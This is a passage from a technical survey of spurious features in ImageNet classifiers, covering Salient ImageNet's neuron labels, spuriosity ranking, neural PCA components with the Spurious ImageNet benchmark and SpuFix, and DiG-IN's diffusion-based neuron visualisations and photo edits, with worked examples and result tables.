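loss(x + z × (1 − c), y)

where c is the combined heatmap of the class's core neurons and z is again random noise. A pixel with c = 1 stays clean, and one with c = 0.1 gets 90 per cent of the noise. The network can therefore reduce its loss most reliably by using the core. If no core heatmap is available, c is set to 1 everywhere and the training becomes ordinary training. This matters for photographs like that of the matchstick, where the flame is the best evidence left.

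When every photograph had noise, the networks adapted to the noise and did worse on clean photographs. Singla and colleagues therefore added it to a random half of the batches. They also tried a penalty on the gradient of the loss outside the core:

‖(1 − c) × gradient of the loss‖²

This penalty is large when small changes to the background would alter the loss, so it discourages the network from using the background without adding noise. They trained ResNet-50 networks four times with each method and averaged the results:

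| Training | Accuracy without noise | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

The combination raised accuracy on photographs with noisy surroundings by almost 12 points without reducing accuracy on clean photographs. Since training and testing used the same kind of noise, part of the gain could come from greater tolerance of noise. But a general tolerance should also have raised accuracy on photographs with noise on the core, where accuracy fell slightly. The results do not show how well the networks would do on real photographs with unusual surroundings.

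The training objective uses only the core labels. If workers had wrongly labelled a sand neuron as core for "fiddler crab", training would have left the sand uncorrupted, and the network could have kept relying on it.

### Ranking photographs by their spurious cues

Wang and colleagues avoided noise altogether by comparing real photographs that do and do not show a cue. They gave each photograph a spuriosity score, which is the average of

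(activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

over all the neurons labelled spurious for the class. Suppose "fiddler crab" has two such neurons, for sand and for sea. The sand neuron has a class mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the sea neuron has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A photograph with activations of 5 and 0.75 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for sand and 0.5 below it for sea, so its score is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a neuron with large activations from dominating the average.

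For each of the 357 classes with a spurious neuron, Wang and colleagues compared the 10 highest-scoring test photographs with the 10 lowest. All 89 networks were less accurate on the low-scoring photographs, by 10 to 30 points. The gap varied much more between classes than between networks, and the correlation between two networks' gaps across classes averaged 0.69. Wang and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same photographs pick up the same cues, which would justify using one robust network's neurons to study all the others.

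The two tests give different results for CLIP. In the noise test, CLIP transformers depended most on the surroundings. In the ranking test, which uses real photographs, CLIP networks not trained on ImageNet's labels did better without the cues than their accuracy with the cues would predict. Real photographs are closer to how people use a classifier, but a crab away from the beach may also differ from other crabs in pose, size or lighting. The noise test avoids this problem because it changes only the chosen region.

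In about 16 per cent of the classes the gap was reversed, and networks did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54 points lower on the high-scoring photographs. The spurious cue is the body of a car, which is core for several other classes, so a network may reasonably predict the car's class instead. In the five classes with the largest reversed gaps, 80 per cent of the high-scoring photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8 per cent of the low-scoring ones. Errors on these photographs are often due to ImageNet's labels, which allow only one answer.

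Wang and colleagues also used the ranking to correct networks, by retraining only the last layer on the 100 lowest-scoring training photographs of each of the 357 classes. This brought the gap below 5 points for five networks but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap. The success of retraining only the last layer suggests that the networks could already detect the core features but gave them too little weight.

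*SpurLens* (2025) measures similar gaps in language models that can process images, but it uses cues proposed by GPT-4 instead of labelled neurons. For "great white shark", the largest gap ranged from 7 to 21 points across five models, with cues such as fish, boats and the ocean. Each figure is the largest gap among 32 candidate cues for that class, so chance alone would make it somewhat too high.

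### Cues without a place in the picture

Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss cues that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. A heatmap can mark a face but not show which property of the face matters. Photographic style is a similar problem, because no single region makes a picture look professional. One practitioner in the study by Singla, Nushi and colleagues suspected that a network recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against clean backgrounds.

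Comparing photographs can sometimes reveal such a cue. Wang and colleagues kept the robust network's neurons and trained only a new last layer to tell blond from brown hair in photographs of celebrities. The heatmaps of some important neurons highlighted the face instead of the hair. The photographs with the highest and lowest activations appeared to show people of different races, so Wang and colleagues inferred that a classifier might associate brown skin with brown hair. They based this inference on the contrast between the two groups of photographs, and the people in them may have differed in other ways too.

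## 2022 to 2023: the labels are disputed and tested on real photographs

For the class "groom", Salient ImageNet's crowd workers gave opposite labels to neurons that seem to detect the same thing. Four of the class's five most important neurons have nearly the same top activating images and similar heatmaps, yet the workers labelled three spurious and one core. The workers split three to two on three of the neurons and four to one on the other. Neuhaus and colleagues describe this case in *Spurious Features Everywhere* and argue that single neurons are the wrong thing to label, and that a heatmap is too little evidence for the label. They also test their own labels on photographs that show a spurious feature without the class object.

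### Objections to labelling single neurons

Singla and Feizi chose five neurons for each class by their average contribution to the class score, so the five could be alike. Neuhaus and colleagues took the five training photographs that most activate each neuron and counted how often two neurons of a class shared a photograph. Five neurons with identical top photographs would give 50 matches. The three classes with the most overlap, "badger", "king snake" and "groom", had between 24 and 28. For "badger", three neurons had exactly the same five photographs.

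Duplicates waste the labellers' time and push other features out of the top five. About 15 per cent of the training photographs for "hummingbird" show a bird feeder, and another 15 per cent show part of one. None of the five neurons that the workers saw for that class picks out the feeder.

Neuhaus and colleagues also object that classes whose photographs look quite different share neurons. Five photographs from one class are therefore a poor guide to what a neuron detects in other classes.

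Their most important objection is that the labels don't show whether a spurious feature is harmful. A heatmap that falls beside the object shows where a neuron is active, but not whether the feature it marks could make the classifier predict the class. The noise test doesn't show this either. To show harm, one has to show that the feature is enough to produce the prediction when the object is absent.

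### Splitting a class score into components

Neuhaus and colleagues replaced single neurons with weighted combinations of neurons, which they call neural PCA components. PCA stands for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which data points differ.

They first multiply each last-layer activation by the class's weight for that neuron, which gives the list

ψ = (w₁a₁, w₂a₂, …, w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈)

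The class score is the sum of this list plus the constant b. Let m be the average of ψ over the class's training photographs. The analysis finds the direction v₁ along which the photographs differ most from m, then the direction v₂ at right angles to v₁ along which they differ most, and so on until there are 2,048 directions, each of length 1. These are the eigenvectors of the class's covariance matrix, the sum of (ψ − m)(ψ − m)ᵀ over the same photographs.

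Since the directions form a complete set of axes, ψ − m is the sum of its projections onto them. Adding up the entries on both sides gives

class score = α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈ + (sum of the entries of m) + b

where the contribution of component l is

α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ − m))

The last two terms of the class score are the same for every image, so all differences in the score come from the α values. The second factor of α_l measures how far an image lies from the class average along v_l. The first factor is how much the class score changes per unit of that distance. If the entries of v_l sum to nearly zero, photographs can differ widely along v_l with little effect on the score. Reversing v_l changes the sign of both factors and leaves α_l unchanged.

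An invented network with two neurons shows the calculation. For "hummingbird", neuron A has a weight of 2, neuron B has a weight of 0.5, and the constant is zero. The class has four training photographs.

| Photograph | A | B | Weighted A | Weighted B | α₁ | α₂ | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large feeder | 2.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | +3.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| No feeder | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
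| Part of a feeder, bird hovering | 1.2 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0 | +0.2 | 5.2 |
| Part of a feeder, bird perched | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 4.8 |

The weighted activations average 3 and 2, so the fixed part of the score is 5. The photographs vary most along v₁ = (0.8, 0.6), and the other direction is v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). The first photograph differs from the average by (2, 1.5). Its distance along v₁ is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.5, and the entries of v₁ add up to 1.4, so α₁ is 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5. Its distance along v₂ is 0, so the score is 5 + 3.5 = 8.5.

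Both neurons are most active for the photograph with the large feeder, so someone who inspected them one at a time would see the same picture twice. The two components have different top photographs. One follows the feeder, and the other follows what the bird is doing, which hardly affects the score.

The analysis may give no component to a feature that appears to the same degree in every photograph of a class, because such a feature raises the average but adds no variation. Ranking neurons by their average contribution would favour that feature, but would tend to miss one that is strong in only 15 per cent of the photographs.

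### A picture that starts from grey

For each component, Neuhaus and colleagues made a picture by maximising

α_l(g + δ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 30

where g is a plain grey image in which every value is 0.5. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist several kinds of small change. The search took 200 steps. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 0.08, which is far less than the feature attacks allowed.

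A feature attack mostly strengthens what is already in a photograph. When the starting image is grey, whatever appears comes from the network. For one "hummingbird" component, the resulting picture shows a feeder and no bird.

For each class, the researchers made such pictures for the 128 components with the most variation. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the class. The search had raised only α_l, which is one part of the class score, so a high probability was not guaranteed. If a picture shows only the feeder and the network gives the hummingbird class a high probability, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that prediction.

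A machine learning researcher then looked at the ten components of every class, each with its picture, five top training photographs and heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and gave 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and removed any the two disagreed on, leaving 322 components in 233 classes.

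Under this rule, a component with verdicts as divided as those for "groom" would not have counted as spurious. The second person saw only the components that the first had marked, so the check could remove false alarms but not find spurious components that the first person had missed.

### Photographs with the feature but without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways a spurious feature can be harmful, and one feature can do harm in both. In a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts the class for images that contain the feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. An ordinary test set may never reveal this, because every photograph in it belongs to one of the classes and few show a feeder alone. A spurious shared feature occurs in two classes but more often in one, and the classifier mistakes photographs of the other class for that one.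 Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

To find real examples, the researchers ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by their α value for a spurious component. They examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class, and kept those in which the object was absent and for which three standard networks also predicted the class. This left between 77 photographs (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car").

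All four networks classified bird feeders as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and leafy plants as "koala". They classified feeders as "hummingbird" even when there were bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, and many of the photographs it supplied for that class showed red flowers instead, so the researchers added feeders from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

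The researchers discarded every photograph on which the four networks disagreed, so the agreement among the networks is not a result. They did find a number of photographs on which all four agreed, which shows that graffiti without a train can trigger "freight car" in networks other than the one used to find the component. Because they selected the photographs this way, we cannot estimate from them how often this happens.

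### Spurious ImageNet and its score

Neuhaus and colleagues built the Spurious ImageNet dataset to compare classifiers. It covers one spurious feature for each of 100 classes, with 75 photographs per class. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it contained the feature but not the object, and at least two of the same four networks predicted the class.

The score, an AUC (area under the curve), compares these photographs with the ordinary test photographs of the class. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random photograph of the object a higher probability for the class than a random photograph of the feature alone. Suppose a classifier gives "hummingbird" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three photographs of hummingbirds, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two photographs of feeders. The hummingbird has the higher probability in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.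 A classifier that ignored feeders should score 1. The score for the whole dataset is the average over the 100 classes.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | not tested | 0.943 |
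| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | not tested | 0.931 |
| CLIP ViT-L | LAION-2B (images with captions), then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, helped both transformers and convolutional networks. A plausible reason is that flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes there, so a network has to learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. Most networks lost part of the gain when the final training stage went back to 1,000 classes, but two Swin transformers improved, from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898. Among networks trained only on the 1,000 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear advantage for transformers over convolutional networks.

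The researchers kept photographs that fooled at least two of four particular networks, so the comparison is unfair to those four and probably to their close relatives. An ordinary ResNet-50 that was not used in the selection scored 0.851, well above the more accurate ConvNeXt-L, a smaller version of which was used. Salient ImageNet's robust ResNet-50 was not used in the selection either, but it scored only 0.651, so selection is unlikely to be the main reason for its low score.

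A network can also have a high AUC and still make many wrong predictions, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. The ConvNeXt-L with both stages of training had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, but it predicted "quill" for most of the photographs of handwriting (Neuhaus and colleagues give both 71 and 76 per cent). Its AUC for "puck" was 0.69, and it predicted "puck" for all 75 photographs. The puck is tiny or out of sight in the training photographs, and the researchers conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like.

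Neuhaus and colleagues published these scores in 2023 at ICCV, a computer vision conference, and the scores describe the classifiers of that time. *SpurLens* applies its own test to the same 100 classes. It measures the gap between how well a model recognises an object with a feature present and with it missing. For "indigo bunting", a bird for which Neuhaus and colleagues had found twigs to be a spurious feature, the largest gap ranged from 0 to 7 points across the five models. A small gap does not rule out that twigs alone could make a model report the bird.

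### SpuFix: subtracting the spurious part of the score

Once the class score is a sum of contributions, one can remove the part that comes from a spurious component. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, is

new class score = class score − sum of max(α_l, 0) over the class's spurious components

In the two-neuron example, suppose a photograph of a feeder without a bird has weighted activations of 4.6 and 3.2. Its α₁ is 2.8 and its score for "hummingbird" is 7.8. SpuFix lowers the score to 5.0, which changes the prediction if the highest-scoring other class has a score of 6. The photograph of a hummingbird without a feeder has a negative α₁, so its score stays at 1.5.

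The score of 5.0 is the class average, and the correction cannot lower a component's contribution below the average. The score still includes whatever the feeder contributes in an average hummingbird photograph. SpuFix should therefore remove less when a feature appears in nearly every photograph of its class.

The method needs no retraining and can transfer to other networks. For each spurious component, the researchers look for the direction in the other network's weighted activations that varies most closely with α_l over the training photographs of the class. They then subtract the positive contributions along that direction.

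SpuFix raised the robust network's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. The AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, including "bookshop" (from 0.332 to 0.932) and "flagpole" (from 0.279 to 0.819). An AUC below 0.5 for "bookshop" means that the uncorrected network usually gave a higher probability of "bookshop" to photographs without a bookshop than to photographs of one. Neuhaus and colleagues regard part of the lost accuracy as an improvement, because cropping removes the object from some test photographs of classes such as "balance beam", and the network had classified these correctly only by using the surroundings.

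Other networks gained less. The ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet rose from 0.803 to 0.819, and the one with both stages of training rose from 0.910 to 0.913. Their accuracy did not change.

These gains could be partly circular, since the same α values were used to choose the photographs and to correct the network. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten more photographs for each of three classes, without using the components or any network's predictions, and ran the robust network on them.

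| Class, and what the photographs show | Predicted as the class | With SpuFix | Average probability | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird: bird feeders | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola: buildings and canals | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole: US flags | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Before the correction, the network classified 21 of the 30 photographs as showing an object that was not there. This is the clearest evidence that the features are harmful, because no classifier was used to choose the images. But the test was small, covering only the robust network and three classes that the researchers picked.

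*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later found some of the same features with a different method. It traces a class score back through the layers of a transformer, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. It applies this method to seven photographs, each containing the spurious feature of a different Spurious ImageNet class. Every trace included a sparse autoencoder feature for that spurious feature. For "freight car", the final stages of the trace combined features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

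Switching off the spurious one for each class raised the mean AUC from 0.854 to 0.904 and lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. SpuFix reached an AUC of 0.917 on the same test. These averages cover seven classes, so they shouldn't be compared with the scores for all 100 classes. The study supports the claim that transformers use these features, although its researchers knew in advance what they were looking for.

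### Comparing the two sets of labels

Salient ImageNet has 630 spurious labels, almost twice the 322 that Neuhaus and colleagues found, but the totals are little evidence of which method is better. The two groups used different robust networks, and Singla and Feizi judged five neurons per class, while Neuhaus and colleagues judged ten components. Singla and Feizi also wanted to find any spurious feature, including the many that never trigger a prediction by themselves, so they intended their rule to accept more candidates.

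Neuhaus and colleagues point out that 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet have no spurious neuron in the earlier study, among them "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". But they chose those 100 classes from their own findings, which favours their method. Conversely, the crowd workers in the earlier study found spurious neurons in 357 classes, and at least 124 of those have no spurious component in Neuhaus and colleagues' results.

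For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues computed components on the network that Singla and Feizi had used, and compared the top five components of each class with the top five neurons. The components had fewer top photographs in common than the neurons did. For "groom", where four neurons had shown nearly the same thing, three components picked out brides, ceilings with lamps, and trees or bushes, all of which are spurious. For "king snake", one component picked out hands.

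Some components were duplicates. The worst class was "lumbermill", with ten matches, where two pairs of components overlapped and showed tree trunks or planks. For "barbershop", the components had eight matches and the neurons six. The comparison supports the claim that components show a labeller more of the variety in a class. It is weaker evidence that they find more spurious features, because the examples come from the most extreme classes and the researchers, rather than crowd workers, judged the components.

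### Neurons that carry core and spurious content together

Both groups assume that each neuron or component is either core or spurious for a given class. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, describe neurons that fit neither label. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell benign from malignant skin lesions in medical photographs. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do, so the patch is a spurious feature for "benign".

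They then retrained only the last layer on a small set of photographs in which patches were equally common in both classes. They pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions to create the malignant examples with patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64 to 86 per cent, while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94 to 78. The retraining set 96 per cent of the last layer's weights to zero, compared with 65 per cent in a similar experiment with land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds.

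Heatmaps for single neurons showed that some were active mainly on the patch or the edge of the image, and the retraining had switched these neurons off. Others were active on the lesion whether or not there was a patch. A third kind was active on the lesion when there was no patch, but on the patch when there was one. The retrained network still relied partly on these mixed neurons, so its predictions could depend on the patch.

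The label of a mixed neuron depends on which photographs the labeller sees. The neuron looks spurious if all five photographs show patches, and core if they all show bare skin. More labellers or a stricter vote would not help, because they could all describe the photographs correctly. Le and colleagues do not say how common such neurons are. They caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate and that the results may not apply to other datasets.

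Later studies replaced the two labels with a number. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a neuron spurious score, which measures how much a neuron depends on spurious features, and applies it to convolutional networks and transformers. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, used artificial images that join a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit. The object determines the class, and the digit is spurious because it usually appears with a particular class.

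To measure how much an activation depends on each half, they swapped one half for that of another image and kept the other half fixed. If C is the change in the activation after swapping the photograph, and S the change after swapping the digit, then

core share = C / (C + S)

averaged over many images. If swapping the photograph changes an activation by 3 and swapping the digit changes it by 1, the core share is 75 per cent.

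In a network trained on images where the digit predicted the class, many last-layer neurons had a core share near 50 per cent. Before the network averaged each grid of activations into one number, individual positions in a grid often had a core share near 0 or 100 per cent, because some lay over the digit and others over the object. Chew and Wang conclude that averaging causes most of the mixing between core and spurious signals. In a network that ends with this averaging, "core" and "spurious" can describe a neuron's activity at one place in the image better than they describe the neuron as a whole.

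Retraining the last layer raised the core share of the network's output from 70 to 82 per cent. When Chew and Wang also replaced the plain average with one that learns which positions to include, the share reached 95 per cent, about the same as in a network trained on images where the digit was uninformative.

Neural PCA components are weighted sums of the same averaged activations, so they can contain the same mixture. In the two-neuron example, a weighted sum separates the feeder from the rest, but fixed weights can't be relied on to separate the lesion from the patch when a neuron switches from one to the other. Counting positions separately also has limits, because the digit and the object never overlap in these test images, while the wires in front of a cougar cover its fur and a cue such as lighting falls on the object itself.

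## 2023 to 2024: diffusion models draw a neuron's preferred image and edit real photographs

Replacing the sand in a photograph of a crab, while leaving the crab unchanged, would show how much a classifier relies on the sand. Noise and plain squares can't do this because they obscure the sand without replacing it with anything plausible. By 2023, text-to-image generators could redraw part of a photograph convincingly, and Augustin and colleagues built DiG-IN (short for "diffusion guidance for investigating networks") on one of them. The method draws a neuron's preferred image from scratch and edits real photographs to raise or lower the neuron's activation.

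### How a latent diffusion model draws

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. Early versions worked directly on pixels, and producing 50,000 images took about five days on one powerful graphics processor. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the process to a compressed version of the image, called the latent. An encoder E turns an image into this smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder D turns the latent back into an image. DiG-IN's generator, Stable Diffusion, has this design. In its first public versions, an image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values and its latent has 16,384.

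A separate network learns to remove the noise. During training, the computer mixes the latent z₀ of a training image with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t × z₀ + √(1 − α_t) × ε

The number α_t is close to 1 for small t, where the latent is almost clean, and close to 0 at the last step T, where it is almost pure noise. The network receives z_t, the step t and an encoding C of the image's caption, and training reduces the average of

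‖ε − (predicted noise)‖²

The caption enters through cross-attention, a mechanism that computes how much weight each word should have at each place in the latent.

To draw a picture, the computer begins with pure noise z_T and works back to z₀. DiG-IN uses a sampler called DDIM, which Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, also use. At each step it estimates the clean latent, then adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise e:

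clean estimate = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) × e) / √α_t

z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} × (clean estimate) + √(1 − α_{t−1}) × e

For example, suppose the latent is a single number, z_t = 1.0, with α_t = 0.36 and α_{t−1} = 0.64. If the predicted noise is 0.5, the clean estimate is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0, and the next latent is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

Pictures made this way follow the prompt only loosely. To strengthen its effect, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and the sampler combines the two:

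e = w × (prediction with the prompt) + (1 − w) × (prediction with the empty text)

Stable Diffusion sets w to 7.5 by default. Predictions of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 with the empty text then give 3.75 − 2.6 = 1.15, which greatly exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The prediction for the empty text has a weight of −6.5, so changing the empty text's encoding can alter the picture a lot.

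### Carrying the neuron's gradient back through every step

DDIM adds no fresh randomness along the way. The finished latent therefore depends only on the starting noise, the encoding of the prompt and the encoding of the empty text. DiG-IN adjusts all three, and gives each step t its own prompt encoding C_t and its own empty-text encoding ∅_t. For a neuron with activation a, it searches for the values that maximise

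a(D(z₀(z_T, C₁, …, C_T, ∅₁, …, ∅_T)))

As in DGN-AM, the method from 2016, the generator and the classifier stay fixed. The classifier can be any network that has gradients, so it doesn't need to be adversarially robust.

The backward pass goes through every denoising step and normally needs the intermediate results of all of them, which would soon fill a graphics processor's memory. Augustin and colleagues avoid this with gradient checkpointing, which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed for deep networks in general in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*. The computer stores results at only a few points and recalculates the others from the nearest stored point when the backward pass needs them.

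If a chain of 100 equal layers is split into 10 segments, the computer has to hold one set of results for each segment and one for each of the 10 layers in the current segment, which makes 20 sets instead of 100. Chen and colleagues used this method to cut the memory for a 1,000-layer network from 48 to 7 gigabytes, which required about one extra forward pass. In DiG-IN, each denoising step is one segment.

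The search adjusts far more numbers than it did in DGN-AM, which adjusted 4,096. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a text encoding consists of 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. With two encodings per step, ten steps give the search more than a million numbers to adjust, more than the image has pixel values. The denoising steps presumably keep noise out of the picture, because each one moves the latent towards something typical of real images. A limit on how many numbers the search can adjust can't explain the lack of noise. The denoising steps could become less effective if the search pushes the encodings far from those of any real text.

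An adjusted text encoding no longer corresponds to words, so the picture is the only readable result of the search. Mokady and colleagues point out the same loss of correspondence in optimised text encodings generally. *DEXTER* (2025) also uses Stable Diffusion to activate neurons, but it optimises a prompt made of real words.

### Choosing where the search begins

Different starting points can lead the search to different pictures, so DiG-IN automatically selects a starting prompt related to the neuron. It first finds the five training photographs that activate the neuron most. CogAgent, a model that answers questions about images, lists the most important objects in them. For each object, Stable Diffusion draws eight pictures from the prompt "a photograph of a [object]". The prompt whose pictures have the highest average activation supplies the starting encoding.

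This stage already partly separates a cue from the things around it. If all five photographs show crabs on sand, the list might contain "crab" and "sand", and some of the pictures generated for "sand" will probably contain no crab. Comparing the activations for the two words then gives evidence about which one the neuron responds to that the photographs alone could not. The comparison is less useful if the generator puts sand under every crab it draws. This stage can also miss a feature that CogAgent wouldn't list as an object, such as a texture or a kind of lighting, although the search that follows may still find it.

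### Neurons that respond to different kinds of water

Augustin and colleagues tested the method on an SE-ResNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For two of its last-layer neurons, 494 and 798, the best word on the list was "water". For neuron 90 it was "hill". The table gives the activations for two images of each kind, as Augustin and colleagues published them:

| Neuron | Strongly activating training photographs | Pictures from the prompt alone | Pictures from DiG-IN |
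|---|---|---|---|
| 494 ("water") | 7.95 and 7.24 | 0.02 and 2.12 | 17.61 and 16.42 |
| 798 ("water") | 5.84 and 5.31 | 0.81 and 0.35 | 10.66 and 12.83 |
| 90 ("hill") | 7.57 and 5.89 | 0.23 and 2.51 | 7.90 and 15.13 |

Ordinary pictures of water hardly activate either water neuron, so "water" is a poor description of both. DiG-IN's pictures show that the two respond to different kinds of water, and so do neurons 319 and 373. Each of the four neurons had an average activation between 12.66 and 18.21 on the pictures made for it, and at most 2.67 on pictures made for any of the others. This shows that the search found something specific to each neuron, without relying on anyone's interpretation of the pictures.

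Augustin and colleagues found similar groups of neurons for other subjects. Four neurons all seem to respond to red sand, but one prefers piles of it and another larger chunks. The preferred images of four neurons for leaves range from yellow leaves on the ground to green leaves in bushes. These differences could matter for labelling, because classes such as "fireboat" and "drake" may appear with different kinds of water.

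The pictures also activate neurons more strongly than any training photograph does. For each of 16 further neurons, Augustin and colleagues found that the generated pictures' average activation was higher than the highest activation in the training set. The average was typically about two thirds higher, and ranged from 3 per cent higher to slightly more than double.

A generated picture can activate a neuron much more than photographs do for a harmless reason. The neuron's activation is an average over a grid of positions, so a photograph half filled with water might have an activation of 7, while a picture filled with the same water has 14. But the search may also have added details that no photograph contains, and the activation alone isn't enough to tell which happened. In either case, the pictures show the extreme end of the neuron's range, and people who have seen only extreme examples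 are bad at predicting moderate activations.

### Editing a photograph without changing the class object

DiG-IN's edited photographs are more useful than the images it generates from scratch for judging whether a feature is core or spurious. In a neuron counterfactual of a crab photograph, the neuron's activation changes while the crab stays almost the same, so one can compare the classifier's output before and after the edit.

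The generator must first be able to reproduce the photograph. Mokady and colleagues do this in two stages. They run DDIM backwards from the photograph's latent to noise with w = 1, which leaves the prompt's effect unexaggerated, and record the latent at every step. If the generator then starts from that noise with the usual w of 7.5, it drifts away from the record, because the higher value magnifies the small error made at each step. In the second stage, the computer therefore adjusts the empty-text encoding at each step to minimise

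‖z*_{t−1} − z_{t−1}‖²

where z* is the recorded latent and z the new one. The prompt and the generator stay the same. DiG-IN takes the prompt from a captioning model, which adds details to "an image of a" and the class name.

The search then starts from this reconstruction and maximises

a(x) − w₁‖S ⊙ (z − E(x̂))‖² − w₂‖S ⊙ (x − x̂)‖²

Here x̂ is the original photograph, x is the edited one, and z is the latent of x. A segmentation network called HQ-SAM produces the mask S, which is about 1 on the class object and 0 elsewhere. The latent uses a smaller version of the mask and the pixels use a full-sized one. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the constants w₁ and w₂ set how strongly the search penalises changes to the object. To lower the neuron's activation, the search maximises −a(x) with the same penalties.

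Suppose a photograph has four pixels, two on the crab and two on the sand, and an edit changes their values by 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The squared changes add up to 0.51, but only the 0.01 from the crab counts towards the penalty. The search can therefore replace the beach without a penalty, while even a small change to the crab lowers the total score.

Augustin and colleagues published six edited photographs for each of eight pairs of class and neuron that Salient ImageNet labels spurious. The table averages the network's confidence in the class over the six:

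| Class | Neuron | Activation lowered | Original image | Activation raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab | 870 | 18% | 92% | 98% |
| Prairie chicken | 565 | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Great white shark | 1697 | 25% | 58% | 73% |
| American alligator | 341 | 2% | 18% | 24% |
| Albatross | 1697 | 42% | 92% | 99% |
| Bee | 595 | 42% | 71% | 59% |
| Dogsled | 0 | 57% | 94% | 98% |
| Gondola | 1772 | 87% | 99% | 99% |

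For "fiddler crab", raising the neuron's activation added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand. Without the sand, the network usually stopped predicting "fiddler crab", even though the crab was still clearly visible. For "prairie chicken", a North American grouse, the same edits added and removed dry grass. Lowering the activation reduced the network's confidence for 45 of the 48 photographs. The effect was smallest for gondolas, which fits the earlier noise test.

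The effect of raising the activation is less consistent. Confidence fell in eight photographs, five of which showed bees. In one bee photograph, the neuron's activation rose from 4.13 to 14.61 while confidence in "bee" fell from 91 to 65 per cent. This can happen when the added material raises the scores of other classes more than that of "bee". In one alligator photograph, confidence fell from 60 to 7 per cent. A cue that helps at its usual strength may therefore hurt when there is much more of it.

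These photographs are examples, so the averages describe the edits in the table rather than the whole classes. The edits also replace much of the background, and the penalty allows small changes to the animal. Part of the drop in confidence could come from those changes rather than from the missing sand. A useful control would change the background by the same amount without changing the neuron's activation. If confidence stayed high, the original drop would be due to the sand or something the generator removed with it.

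### The same neurons with feature attacks

Augustin and colleagues compared some of these edits with feature attacks, in which the search changes pixels directly and has no generator. Each cell gives the neuron's activation, followed by the network's confidence in the class:

| Photograph | Original | Feature attack | DiG-IN, activation raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab 1 | 2.24 (93%) | 9.76 (0%) | 5.74 (99%) |
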